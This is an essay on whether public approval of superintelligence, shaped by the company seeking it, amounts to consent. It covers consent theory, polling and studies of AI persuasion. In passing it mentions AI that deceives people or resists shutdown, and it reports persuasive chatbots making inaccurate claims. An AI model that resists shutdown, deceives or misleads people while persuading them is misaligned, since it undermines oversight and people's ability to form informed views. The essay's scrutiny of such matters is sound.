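# Consent shaped by those who seek it: how to judge public approval of superintelligence

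## What consent does, and why it matters where a preference came from

A person who consents to something permits an act that would otherwise wrong them. A surgeon may cut open a patient who has agreed to an operation, but the same cut without her consent is an assault. Political thinkers have long extended the idea from individuals to whole populations, and democratic governments claim to rule by the consent of the governed. Consent has recently become part of the dispute over superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of 2025, calls for a ban on building it until, among other things, there is strong public support. This becomes difficult to judge when those who want the public's approval have also helped produce it.

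Suppose a company wants to build superintelligence, and three in ten people support the plan. Over the next eight years the company supplies its AI assistants to schools and clinics below cost, pays for films in which superintelligent machines cure diseases, funds the institutes that journalists call for comment, and designs its products so that daily life is awkward without them. It tells no lies and threatens nobody. An honest pollster then finds that six in ten people support the plan. The company publishes the figure and announces that the public has given its permission.

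The people who answered the company's poll are adults whose wants are as real as anyone else's, and dismissing their answer seems contemptuous. But the company supplied much of that answer itself. It is the asker, meaning the party that seeks the approval and gains from getting it. Whether the poll result gives the company permission to do anything depends first on what consent is and what gives it force.

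### A power to change what others may do

Philosophers class consent as a normative power, an ability to change people's rights and duties simply by deciding to. Heidi Hurd, in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), likened it to magic because a person can make others' actions permissible with a nod. Richard Healey, in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* (2022), explains consent in terms of duties. Other people have a standing duty not to touch your body, read your private papers or use your property, and you release them from it by consenting. Consent can make an act permissible without visibly changing it, as when an owner's permission makes someone walking through the door a guest rather than a trespasser.

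Healey distinguishes two kinds of control that this might give you. Causal control, which a good lock provides, determines whether others will do something. Normative control determines whether they wrong you by doing it. The company in the example has the chips and the engineers, so it can build the system without the public's help. It cites the poll because it wants to be able to do so without wronging the people who will have to live with the system.

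Consent can also make an act less wrong without making it permissible. David Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), discusses the case of a boxer. Someone who thinks boxing is wrong may deny that a fighter's consent makes the punches permissible, but will probably still admit that they are less seriously wrong than punches thrown at a stranger. Daryl Levinson and David Pozen, in *Disconsents* (2026), a survey of consent across American law, observe that legal rules mostly treat consent as present or absent, while its moral quality varies by degree. So the approval in the example might have some moral weight without amounting to permission.

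Enoch explains this power in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) by arguing that consent matters because autonomy does. An autonomous person is to a considerable extent the author of her own life. If her consent made no difference to what others could permissibly do with her body, she would not be the author of that part of her life, and much the same goes for her property. This explanation gives the critic of the company an argument. If consent gets its force from autonomy, a yes that expresses little autonomy has less force. Enoch warns that this doesn't follow automatically, because a power that exists for the sake of autonomy may keep some of its significance when autonomy is missing, perhaps as a symbol of it.

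Healey thinks autonomy doesn't fully explain why consent matters. He imagines a wife, Mary, who can raise a physical barrier against her husband whenever she likes. She controls what happens to her and whether he would be wronging her. But if only the barrier stops him, something is still badly wrong, because he never treats her consent as a reason. Healey confines his claim to close relationships, and a company hardly has one with a population. Still, his point applies to some extent. A company that keeps working on the public until it gets the answer it wants is treating refusal as an obstacle to overcome, even though the point of refusal is that it can stop the company.

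### Conditions that look at the moment of consent

Saying yes does not always give permission. Levinson and Pozen use "assent" for the bare fact of going along, which may or may not amount to valid consent. The usual conditions for validity are that the person is competent to decide, understands what she is agreeing to, and agrees voluntarily. Tom Dougherty, in *Consent* (2021), frames the philosophers' question similarly, asking how informed, free and competent the consent-giver has to be.

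A. John Simmons gives a longer list in *Consent* (1998), an earlier entry in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Apparent consent may not bind a person who has been misled, who is ignorant of crucial facts through no negligence of her own, or who is too young, drunk or disturbed to decide. It fails if someone extracts it by coercion, exploitation or undue influence. Simmons adds that she must intend to consent, and so to change what others may do, and that what she consents to must be acceptable, which rules out agreeing to become a slave.

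Some philosophers think consent requires little understanding. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, reduces the requirement to three things a person must know: that she is giving consent, how to exercise her right to give or refuse it, and what the other party is asking her to consent to. She could know all three and have no idea how she came to want the thing.

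The respondents to the company's poll were sober adults. If we grant that the pollster explained the plan well and that nobody pressured them, their approval meets the conditions of competence, understanding and voluntariness, or at least nothing in the story shows that it fails them. These conditions concern a person's state, and the pressures on her, when she says yes. None of them concerns who formed the preference she already had.

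"Undue influence" comes nearest to an exception. In contract law, it means using another person's trust or dependence to get a signature. The influence can build up over years, as when a carer gradually gains power over an elderly relative. A critic of the company could try to extend the idea to a whole public, but that would be a considerable stretch, because the doctrine applies to a particular transaction that came out of a relationship of trust or dominance between particular people. A film about machines that cure diseases, shown to forty million strangers, doesn't obviously involve such a relationship or such a transaction.

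There is also a decent reason for the silence. Enoch notes that a patient might accept a blood transfusion out of fear of death, blind obedience to doctors, duty to her family or the wish to finish a philosophy paper, and that, within some limits, her actual consent counts whatever her motives. A surgeon who refused to operate until he was sure that his patient's will to live had a respectable origin would be taking the decision away from her. Anyone who wants to question the origins of the public's approval needs a reason beyond disliking the answer.

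### Wanting, choosing, approving, permitting

The company's announcement conflates preference, choice, approval and consent. A preference is what someone would rather have. A choice is the act of taking one of the options on offer. Approval is a favourable attitude or answer, of the kind a poll records. Consent is an act that permits somebody to do something. John Plamenatz, a political philosopher whom Fabienne Peter quotes in *Choice, Consent, and the Legitimacy of Market Transactions* (2004), held that consent always concerns other people's actions and is essentially the granting of permission.

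People often prefer or approve of something without consenting to it. You may prefer that your neighbour paint his fence green, though he needs no permission from you. You may approve of organ donation without having consented to give up a kidney. Similarly, a person who tells a pollster that she supports superintelligence has reported an attitude. Under Simmons's test of intention, she has consented only if she meant her answer to release the company from a duty, and people rarely answer telephone surveys with that intention.

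Choice is the harder case, because a tradition in economics treats it as consent. Peter's example is Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law. Posner held that someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has consented to the loss, provided there was no fraud or duress. Where it is impractical to get people's express consent to an institution, he also accepted inferring it, for instance by calculating from existing supply and demand what they would have agreed to. On this view markets seem to legitimate themselves, because every sale already involves consent, while governments have to ask for it because they coerce.

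Peter's objection is that a choice shows how someone ranks the available options, but not whether she approves of how they came to be available. A poor man who sells a kidney has chosen the sale over his other options, but it doesn't follow that he consents to the arrangements that left him with those options. A woman who marries may not have consented to the relations between men and women on which marriage rests. The economist Tibor Scitovsky similarly distinguished a shopper's freedom to choose among goods from her influence over which goods exist.

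The company could cite its subscriptions, as well as its poll, as evidence of public approval, since millions of people use its assistants every day. One could object that subscribers only chose this assistant over a rival or over having none, and were never offered a choice about whether anybody should build superintelligence. The economists who equate choice with consent can't even state this objection, because their theory allows only one kind of judgement, the ranking of available options.

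Peter stops short of saying that people consent only to constraints they would have chosen themselves. Almost anyone can imagine a better deal, so by that standard everybody would dissent from everything and the word "consent" would be useless. The company's critic therefore can't win the argument merely by showing that people would have liked more options.

### Preferences that the thing itself produced

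Peter takes people's preferences as given and questions the options they were offered. The company's case raises a further problem because the company seeking consent also worked to shape those preferences.

Economists often treat preferences as exogenous, meaning that they come from outside the system under study and do not change while it operates. An endogenous preference is one that the process or institution being judged has helped to produce. In *Preferences and Politics* (1991), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that what people want depends partly on the legal rules they live under, the options available to them, what they know and what they have grown used to. For example, people tend to demand more money to give up a thing they own than they would have paid to get it, so a rule that assigns a right to one side rather than the other changes how much each side values it. Because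 the law has to assign the right to somebody, legislators cannot consult a set of preferences wholly independent of the law. A government that claims only to be following people's preferences is therefore partly following its own earlier decisions.

Suppose a city spends thirty years building roads for cars and nothing for bicycles. Residents buy cars, move to suburbs that only a car can reach, and come to think of cycling as something for children. The council then surveys them, finds that they prefer driving, and concludes that it built the right roads. The residents are answering honestly, and given how they now live, they aren't mistaken about what they prefer. But if thirty years of cycle lanes would have led the same people to prefer bicycles, they would have approved of whichever policy the council chose, so their approval can't show which policy was better. This objection doesn't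 apply if they would have preferred cars under either policy.

Like the council, the company is asking the public to judge its plan by a preference it helped create, in this case through its products, prices and films. If an opposing campaign had had the same money and the same eight years, the poll might have gone the other way with equally sincere respondents.

Suspicion of this kind is older than Sunstein. Levinson and Pozen trace one line of it to Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist who described how a ruling class secures ordinary people's consent to their own oppression. Critical legal scholars in the later twentieth century added that preferences are often manipulable, and that people adapt them to circumstances they didn't choose and that are often unfair. Despite these criticisms, American law came to rely on consent more heavily than before. Its reluctance to examine where preferences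 come from is understandable, because a court can find out whether somebody held a gun, but the causal history of a want, as Enoch concedes, can be hard to establish. He also grants that nobody's preferences are wholly self-made. If every want has outside causes, then endogeneity alone can't disqualify an approval, and the critic has to point to something about this particular history.

### Keeping the last word and losing authorship

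Enoch's account of autonomy helps describe what might go wrong when a preference's history does matter. He thinks the word "autonomy" covers two values, sovereignty (having the last word on a matter) and nonalienation (living by your own deep commitments).

To illustrate sovereignty, he describes how his daughter, worried about his health, sometimes holds on to the salt at dinner. If he insists and she still refuses, she violates his autonomy, even though salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments. The decision was his to make, so she ought to respect what he actually decided, regardless of what he would have decided under better conditions.

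The 2020 paper gives an example of the opposite pattern, in which a person has sovereignty but lacks nonalienation. A woman in a deeply patriarchal society prefers to go hungry so that her husband and sons can have more food than they need. Nobody forces her, and a neighbour who made her eat might well be violating her sovereignty. But her preference comes from a social order that has wronged her all her life. Enoch argues that however firmly she holds it, acting on it doesn't make her the author of her life, and he compares her to a pawn in someone else's game. His diagnosis rests on the injustice in her history, a criterion that may or may not fit a public that has only seen a lot of advertising. In a note, he also wonders whether she is really exercising sovereignty here or whether it just hasn't been violated.

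The company will defend its poll by appealing to sovereignty, saying that the public has the last word and has given its answer, though a poll doesn't normally give anyone the last word. The critic will appeal to nonalienation and say that the commitments behind that answer are largely the company's. Both can be right, so the two sides can agree on every fact about the survey and still disagree about what it permits.

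A loss of nonalienation doesn't settle the matter for the critic either. Enoch considers a devout Christian Scientist who, facing death, gives in and asks for the blood transfusion that his faith forbids. His request goes against his deepest commitments, but Enoch thinks the doctors should clearly give him the blood, possibly because the decision is his, and possibly for other reasons, such as how much he has to live for. Enoch says people care about both values in politics. A verdict on the company's approval therefore has to rest on the details of what the company asked and did. Anyone judging such an approval needs to answer the following questions, roughly in this order, because a bad enough answer to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant.

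1. What did people approve, who were they, and what was their answer supposed to permit?
2. How far did the asker change what they wanted?
3. Did the asker change it by manipulation?
4. Do people favour the plan because the alternatives are closed, or seem to be?
5. Does it matter that the party doing the shaping is the one that gains?
6. If the approval came only after the act, can it justify the act?
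7. Would the approval survive balanced information and discussion?
8. Who has to prove what, and how firmly?

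## Stating what is being approved, by whom and with what effect

A company that claims the public's permission should be able to say what the permission is for. The company in the example published a percentage but didn't say what the public had approved. The best-known proposal for making superintelligence wait for public approval has a similar gap.

Signatories of the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the statement and released it on 22 October 2025, the same day Bloomberg Law published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Institute's own press release, Hardin's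 *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), is now dated 27 March 2026, although it announces the launch as that day's news. Early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. The list had passed 50,000 names when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Those signatures aren't themselves evidence of public buy-in, since people who sign open letters select themselves.

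Under the Statement, the ban stays until both conditions hold. The text doesn't commit anyone to lifting it then, so public buy-in is necessary for going ahead but may not be enough.

The text also doesn't define "strong public buy-in". It sets no threshold, so one could argue for 51% or 80%, and it doesn't specify which public must approve. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Institute, claimed in the press release that developers had never asked "humanity if this is OK" and that the Institute had, but the Institute had asked 2,000 Americans. The text also leaves open how the question should be worded and how long approval must last. One good poll might be enough, or support might have to continue for years. The description of what is to be approved also varies slightly. The context paragraph above the Statement describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks,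 while the press release uses "most", which would include considerably weaker systems.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, reports the argument over this vagueness in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the ban would be unpleasant to sign. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, answered that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a fair defence of a campaign, but factory inspectors later needed a specific age, and anyone deciding whether the public has bought in needs a similarly definite criterion. Mowshowitz also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who remembers talk there of needing to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people) so that the public would let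 them build it. Approval won that way would meet the Statement's condition as currently written.

### What pollsters have asked

The Institute released a poll with the Statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. The description mentioned scientific discovery, outmanoeuvring human organisations and self-improvement. Respondents also read that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

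The firm classed 64% of respondents as "not bought in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that this group included 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who wanted it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. (The Institute gives money to Transformer's publisher.) Another 16% were "bought in", favouring development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and 16% were "ambiguous". The 34% and the 16% who were bought in add up to half the sample, all of whom would accept superhuman AI under some condition, and a company could quote that half as honestly as the Institute quotes its 64%.

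The other figure in circulation is 5%, which the summary of the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives as the share who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Tegmark used it to claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which counts the undecided and the people content with normal business as opponents of a race. On a separate question in the same survey, 39% of the respondents who knew least about AI supported "unrestricted development". Those supporters alone would make up nearly 6% of the sample, so the 5% depends heavily on how the firm worded the question.

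Most of the 2026 polls measured opinion on the pace of AI development rather than on superintelligence. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share of adults who thought so at 63%. By October it was 64% in an AP-NORC poll, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). That figure measures something different from either 64% in the Institute's survey, one of which is the share who backed an immediate pause. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still want superintelligence eventually. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, most people wanted AI development slowed and very few wanted it stopped completely.

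Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked the clearest recent question about prohibition in September 2026, when it surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports 68% in support and 25% opposed, with 63% of Republicans in favour. But the bill combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, which it defines partly by the ability to resist attempts to shut it down, and few people would vote to keep such a machine legal. The newest result on building the technology is in Mousicos (2026), *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, which reports that at the end of October over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems. This seems to be another Bryson Gillette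 survey, so it may not be independent of the organiser's poll.

The options offered can change the result substantially. For its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June. On the accompanying page, *The AI Safety Majority*, it reports that 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one built under no AI-specific rules. When the alternative came with mandatory safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%. Voters also preferred mandatory standards for AI to an outright ban by 66% to 21%. The 68% support for the Sanders and Casar bill and the 21% support for a ban can both be accurate, because the first group chose between the bill and no bill, while the second was offered a moderate option.

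A majority can also depend on whether the pollster counts people without an opinion. In a Public First survey for Politico, which The Blaze reported in *Poll* (2026), 48% favoured pausing AI development, 31% favoured continuing and 22% didn't know. About 61% of those with an opinion favoured a pause, but less than half of all respondents did.

### What an answer to a pollster can permit

Even if all these polls had come out in favour of building superintelligence, the company would have heard from only a couple of thousand people in each. People answering surveys seldom mean to release anyone from a duty, and those who did could release the company only from its duties to them. Sampling theory allows a good estimate of what everybody else would have said, but that estimate doesn't supply their consent. A surgeon who knows that nine in ten patients with a certain illness accept an operation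 still has to ask each one.

Polls are better at undermining a claim of permission than at establishing one. A favourable poll can give a legislature or regulator a reason to act, if that body has the authority to decide. If a company claims public support and an honest poll finds none, a critic can cite the poll to rebut the claim without showing that anyone was exercising a normative power.

Respondents may also want someone other than the companies to decide. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations and national regulators ranked highest, with technology companies fourth. Someone who likes the idea of superintelligence but thinks a regulator should decide hasn't told a company to go ahead.

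### Majorities, dissenters and people nobody asked

In ordinary consent, people waive only their own rights. If a hundred patients vote 64 to 36 for a risky treatment, the doctor may treat the 64, but the vote doesn't permit her to treat the other 36, because each patient has a separate right against unwanted treatment. But if superintelligence endangers everyone, it also endangers the people who said no, and other people's approval can't waive their rights.

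One reply to a demand for unanimity is that democracies have never needed it. They build airports and nuclear power stations over the objections of people who will live with the noise and the danger. David Estlund, a political philosopher, points out in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that most of us never consented to the government that rules us. He also thinks it implausible that a justification of government must satisfy everyone, because then a Nazi's objection could defeat it. Nor would a unanimity rule be neutral between building superintelligence and banning it. One objector could block superintelligence, and that ban would bind people who never agreed to it, including some who are ill and hope for a cure.

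I think the reply succeeds against a demand for unanimity, but it changes the company's claim.

The justification now rests on a legitimate collective decision rather than on consent. Estlund argues that the legitimacy of such a decision depends on the process that produced it. He thinks the process must be more than fair, because a coin flip is fair and nobody thinks it could justify a law. Democracy's authority comes partly from the expectation that people's views will be at least somewhat intelligent. An opinion poll that the company commissioned isn't such a process, though a referendum or an act of the legislature might be.

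Even a proper vote has limits. Most democracies protect some individual rights from majority decisions, and they usually let the losing side try again at the next election. A decision to build something that nobody can switch off would take away that second chance. Whether a majority may impose a danger on a minority depends on how great the danger is, and the airport example doesn't show that a majority may impose unlimited danger.

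Foreigners are in a weaker position than the outvoted minority, because they have no vote. A signatory of the Statement argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that unless developers have a global consensus behind them, everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but only some will share the gains. States do impose risks across borders, for instance by burning coal, but they can hardly claim that their own voters consented on their neighbours' behalf. Future people can't vote anywhere. That can't give them a veto, because then nobody could ever make a permanent decision, but it does mean that a majority today has to argue from future people's interests and can't claim their approval.

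### Agreeing to a risk that experts dispute

People consent to an act as it is described to them. A patient who agrees to have her appendix out hasn't agreed to lose a kidney. "Superintelligence" covers many things, and people's answers depend on which of them they have in mind. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 67% thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. If everyone answered both questions, at least 33% of the sample agreed with both. Someone who says yes to superintelligence after watching a film about cures has approved of the cures, but may not have approved of a machine that redesigns itself.

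People also need to know that there is a decision to make. In an undated survey by Public First, 44% of Americans didn't know that leading AI laboratories were aiming at superintelligence, and only 23% thought that trying to create it was a good idea.

Experts disagree about the risk. Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10%. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, doesn't expect even AGI any time soon. If consent required knowing the true size of the risk, not even experts could consent.

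Consent in medicine doesn't require that much. A volunteer in the first human trial of a drug doesn't know how dangerous it is, and neither do the doctors. She can still consent as long as she understands that they don't know and roughly how bad the result could be. By the same standard, a person asked about superintelligence needs to understand that the worst outcome is extinction, that specialists disagree widely about how likely that is, and that a mistake may be irreversible. She doesn't have to settle the specialists' disagreement. The comparison favors the company, though, because the volunteer can leave the trial.

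Counting only the opinions of people who know the subject gives different results depending on how one measures knowledge. The share "not bought in" to superhuman AI was 72% among those who scored high on Bryson Gillette's test of what AI can already do, and 49% among those who scored low. The test itself may account for part of this gap, because it gave marks for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. The pattern reversed when respondents rated their own knowledge, with people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge more common among supporters. Deliberative polls, which give a sample of people balanced information before asking their opinions, are better than picking whichever group has the convenient opinion.

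### Substitutes for an answer

If the public says no, or nobody asks, the company can appeal to hypothetical consent by arguing that people would agree if they understood the technology. Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion and they have every reason to think she would accept.

Enoch takes two objections to hypothetical consent seriously. The first is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect unless someone exercises it, much as water you would have had under other conditions doesn't quench your thirst. The second is that hypothetical consent may be redundant. A patient would agree to a transfusion because she wants to live, but her wanting to live already seems to justify the transfusion.

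He answers the charge of redundancy by saying that different patients would agree for different reasons, and the doctor needn't know which. In every case, what matters is that the patient would have said yes. He admits that this answer works less well when the imagined condition is "if she had been rational", because that condition already involves the quality of her reasons. The company's condition, "if they understood", can come to mean the same thing once the company treats every remaining objection as proof that somebody hasn't understood.

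Enoch then compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse the transfusion, one because he fears needles and the other because she is a Christian Scientist. Enoch thinks treating the Christian Scientist is more troubling, because her refusal comes from a commitment she identifies with, whereas the other patient might be glad to lose his fear. Hypothetical consent can therefore serve nonalienation, by tracking people's deep commitments, but not sovereignty, which depends on what the person actually decided, as with the salt at dinner.

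If superintelligence is the public's decision, the claim that people would say yes if they were better informed can't override their actual no. Where nobody has asked them, a hypothetical yes might carry some weight, but the best-informed people disagree, so the company would be guessing at what everyone else would say with more information. The public, unlike an unconscious patient, can also be asked. Supporters of a ban face the same limit. Enoch describes physically stopping a stranger from stepping onto an unstable bridge when there is no time to explain the danger in a language he knows. Once an interpreter arrives and can explain the danger, that justification for holding him back no longer applies.

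Estlund defends a bolder substitute, normative consent, in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011). On his view, if it would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, the refusal is null and the person is under that authority just as if she had agreed. For example, if a ferry is sinking and the only crew member who knows how to launch the lifeboats asks a passenger to follow her orders, he has to obey even if he refuses out of spite. The same goes for citizens who were never asked, because their refusal would also have been null. He argues that it would be wrong to refuse consent to a democracy that makes reasonably good decisions, since widespread disobedience, such as tax evasion, does serious damage.

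The company could use this theory to argue that superintelligence might cure diseases that kill millions, so refusing it is wrong and the public's refusal is null. That argument assumes that refusing is wrong, which the two sides dispute. Estlund's theory is also about authority, the power to give people duties, whereas the company wants permission to endanger them. He notes that people normally keep the power to refuse invasive treatment, such as sex, whatever their reasons. He doubts that the same is true of state coercion but doesn't rule it out. A risk of death seems closer to invasive treatment than a tax does.

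The theory faces objections even in politics. Henry Richardson objected that a settled society may have enough mutual trust without anyone promising to obey, in which case no one has a duty to promise. Edmundson (2011) argues in *Consent & Its Cousins* that such theories have too few of real consent's virtues to establish a duty to obey the law.

David Copp, as Estlund reports, criticises another part of the theory, the rule that a political justification fails if any possible "qualified" point of view could reject it. Qualified views exclude the crazy and the vicious. Copp thinks intuition supports only a weaker rule, that every qualified view must be able to accept the justification. Under Estlund's rule, the company's borrowed argument fails if there is one reasonable objection to the claim that refusal is wrong, and such objections are easy to find. Under Copp's rule, the company would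 have to show that reasonable sceptics could accept the claim, which is easier but still difficult.

Copp also observed that Estlund's rule conflicts with the plausible idea that unanimous actual consent is enough. Estlund accepts the conflict. He replies that people change their minds, and that while it is fair to hold a buyer to a contract for a car, it isn't fair to hold a middle-aged citizen to a justification he accepted in college. On this argument, even unanimous approval might not justify building something irreversible. Taken strictly, the argument would rule out most permanent decisions, since reasonable people can come to object to almost anything. It is more persuasive as a reason to require that approval last for some time before anyone takes an irreversible step based on it.

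### A specification to write first

A judge should settle these matters before seeing any results, because once the level of approval is known, it is easy to find a principled case for a threshold just below it. The specification for the company's plan might read as follows.

1. The act is training a system that could greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Releasing the system needs separate approval.
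2. A yes gives the legislature a reason to license the training. It doesn't permit the company to start, and it waives no dissenter's rights.
3. The population is every adult in the country, including people who have never used AI. It doesn't speak for anyone abroad, so the government has to deal with other countries by treaty.
4. The question offers "never", "only after confirmation that people can control it" and "now" as separate answers. It mentions extinction and the range of expert opinion.
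5. At least three-quarters of respondents can say afterwards what the worst outcome is and that experts disagree about its likelihood. Otherwise the result doesn't count.
6. Approval means 60% of everyone asked, with "don't know" counting as no approval. Conditional answers count only once the condition holds.
7. Two polls at least two years apart have to reach that figure, and the approval lapses if the plan changes substantially.
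8. Nobody may make up a shortfall with claims about what people would have said or ought to have said.

Another judge could defend different figures. By the figures used here, the company's six in ten might just reach the threshold, but it would fail on duration because it comes from a single poll. The company could fix this by polling again in two years, while its films and cheap assistants continued to influence the public.

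## Finding out how far the asker changed the public's preference

If the company polls again in two years, the result will partly reflect the company's own influence on the public. To interpret either poll, a judge needs to know the counterfactual support, which is the share of people who would have approved, on the same date and in answer to the same question, without the asker's influence. The asker's effect is actual approval minus counterfactual support.

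Nobody can observe counterfactual support directly, because the country lives through the eight years only once. The obvious substitute is the level of approval before the campaign. In the company's case that was three in ten, and it is now six in ten, so the company seems to have produced half of the present approval. But a before-and-after difference mixes two things:

change in approval = asker's effect + change that would have happened anyway

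Many things that affect approval would have happened without the company. Hospitals might have had good results with a rival's software, and over eight years some older people die and some children become adults. Outside events can also lower approval. Suppose an accident at another laboratory would have cut approval from 30% to 15%, but the company's films kept it at 30%. The before-and-after difference is zero, although the company's effect is 15 points.

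Researchers deal with this by using a control group. They randomly assign people to receive an influence or not, so that the groups differ on average in nothing else, and use the untreated group to estimate what would have happened to the treated group without the influence. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports an experiment in which 4,088 Americans talked to chatbots, most about a policy topic and a quarter, the control group, about travel. People's opinions were more spread out after the policy conversations than before, and the increase was statistically significant. But the difference from the travel group was not significant, so the policy discussions may not have caused the increase. Without the control group, someone could have concluded that discussing policy with a chatbot drives people apart.

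A judge also has to decide which of the company's activities to remove from the counterfactual "without the asker's influence." The company sells assistants as well as making films, and people learn about AI from using any assistant. I would keep its ordinary sales and remove what it did to win approval, including supplying schools and clinics below cost. Another judge could draw the line elsewhere, but should state it in the specification alongside the threshold.

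### Four ways to change an answer

The asker can change people's beliefs, their tastes, the options they think they have, or the question they answer.

A person's beliefs are what she takes to be true. After a film about machines that cure diseases, she may think such cures are ten years away, though she used to think they were fantasy. Her tastes are what she likes and cares about, and they can change while her beliefs stay the same. If she has talked to a friendly assistant every day since school, she may no longer mind the idea of machines that outdo people, though she has learned nothing new about them.

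The company can also change what she thinks the alternatives are, without changing her tastes or her beliefs about the technology. If she becomes convinced that somebody will build superintelligence whatever the public says, she may approve of this company doing it without thinking any better of the plan. The company can also change the question and get a different answer without changing her mind, as the AI Policy Institute's results on data centres showed.

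A pollster can partly separate the effects of wording, beliefs, perceived options and tastes. Giving half the sample the original question and the other half a neutrally worded one shows the effect of the wording. To see how much approval depends on mistaken beliefs, the pollster can ask people how likely they think cures and disasters are, give them accurate information, and measure how their approval changes. If approval drops when people hear that a slower path is available, it depended on what they thought the options were. Tastes are the hardest to isolate, partly because people who enjoy an assistant will probably believe good news about its maker.

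Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes one firm's tests of arguments about AI risk and regulation. Conservatives were more receptive to specific interventions than to "more regulation", so a pollster could get two different levels of support from the same people. The argument that AI is making people dumber didn't work especially well, because users didn't think it was happening to them. People who want AI regulated are therefore shaping opinion too, so counterfactual support is what the public would think without the asker's influence but with everyone else's still in place.

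### What a conversation with an AI can do

Researchers have measured the persuasive effect of conversational AI more thoroughly than the effects of most other things on the company's list. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked by text with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in average final opinion between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

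The average effect across the tested conditions was 9.4 points. A system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift people by an estimated 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by an estimated 26.5 points. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model in one test and 52% in another.

The models persuaded mostly by supplying information. Instructing them to give facts and evidence worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values, and tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This suggests that the models persuaded people by changing their beliefs, though not always to true ones. Automated checking, which the researchers validated against professional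 fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, against 16% on average. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to fabricate information didn't make it significantly more persuasive. How well such persuasion works doesn't settle whether it is manipulative.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The control group also talked to an AI, but about a neutral, non-political topic, so chatting with a machine can't by itself explain the AI's effect. On ten UK policy positions, AI moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did. Ordinary members of the public moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9,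 and elite debaters, four of them world champions, 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote and how quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Listeners were also poor at spotting false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

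These effects faded. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 study, the researchers contacted participants again in September, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the policy positions once more. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance, but not this follow-up. However, it covers a longer period than earlier follow-ups of AI persuasion.

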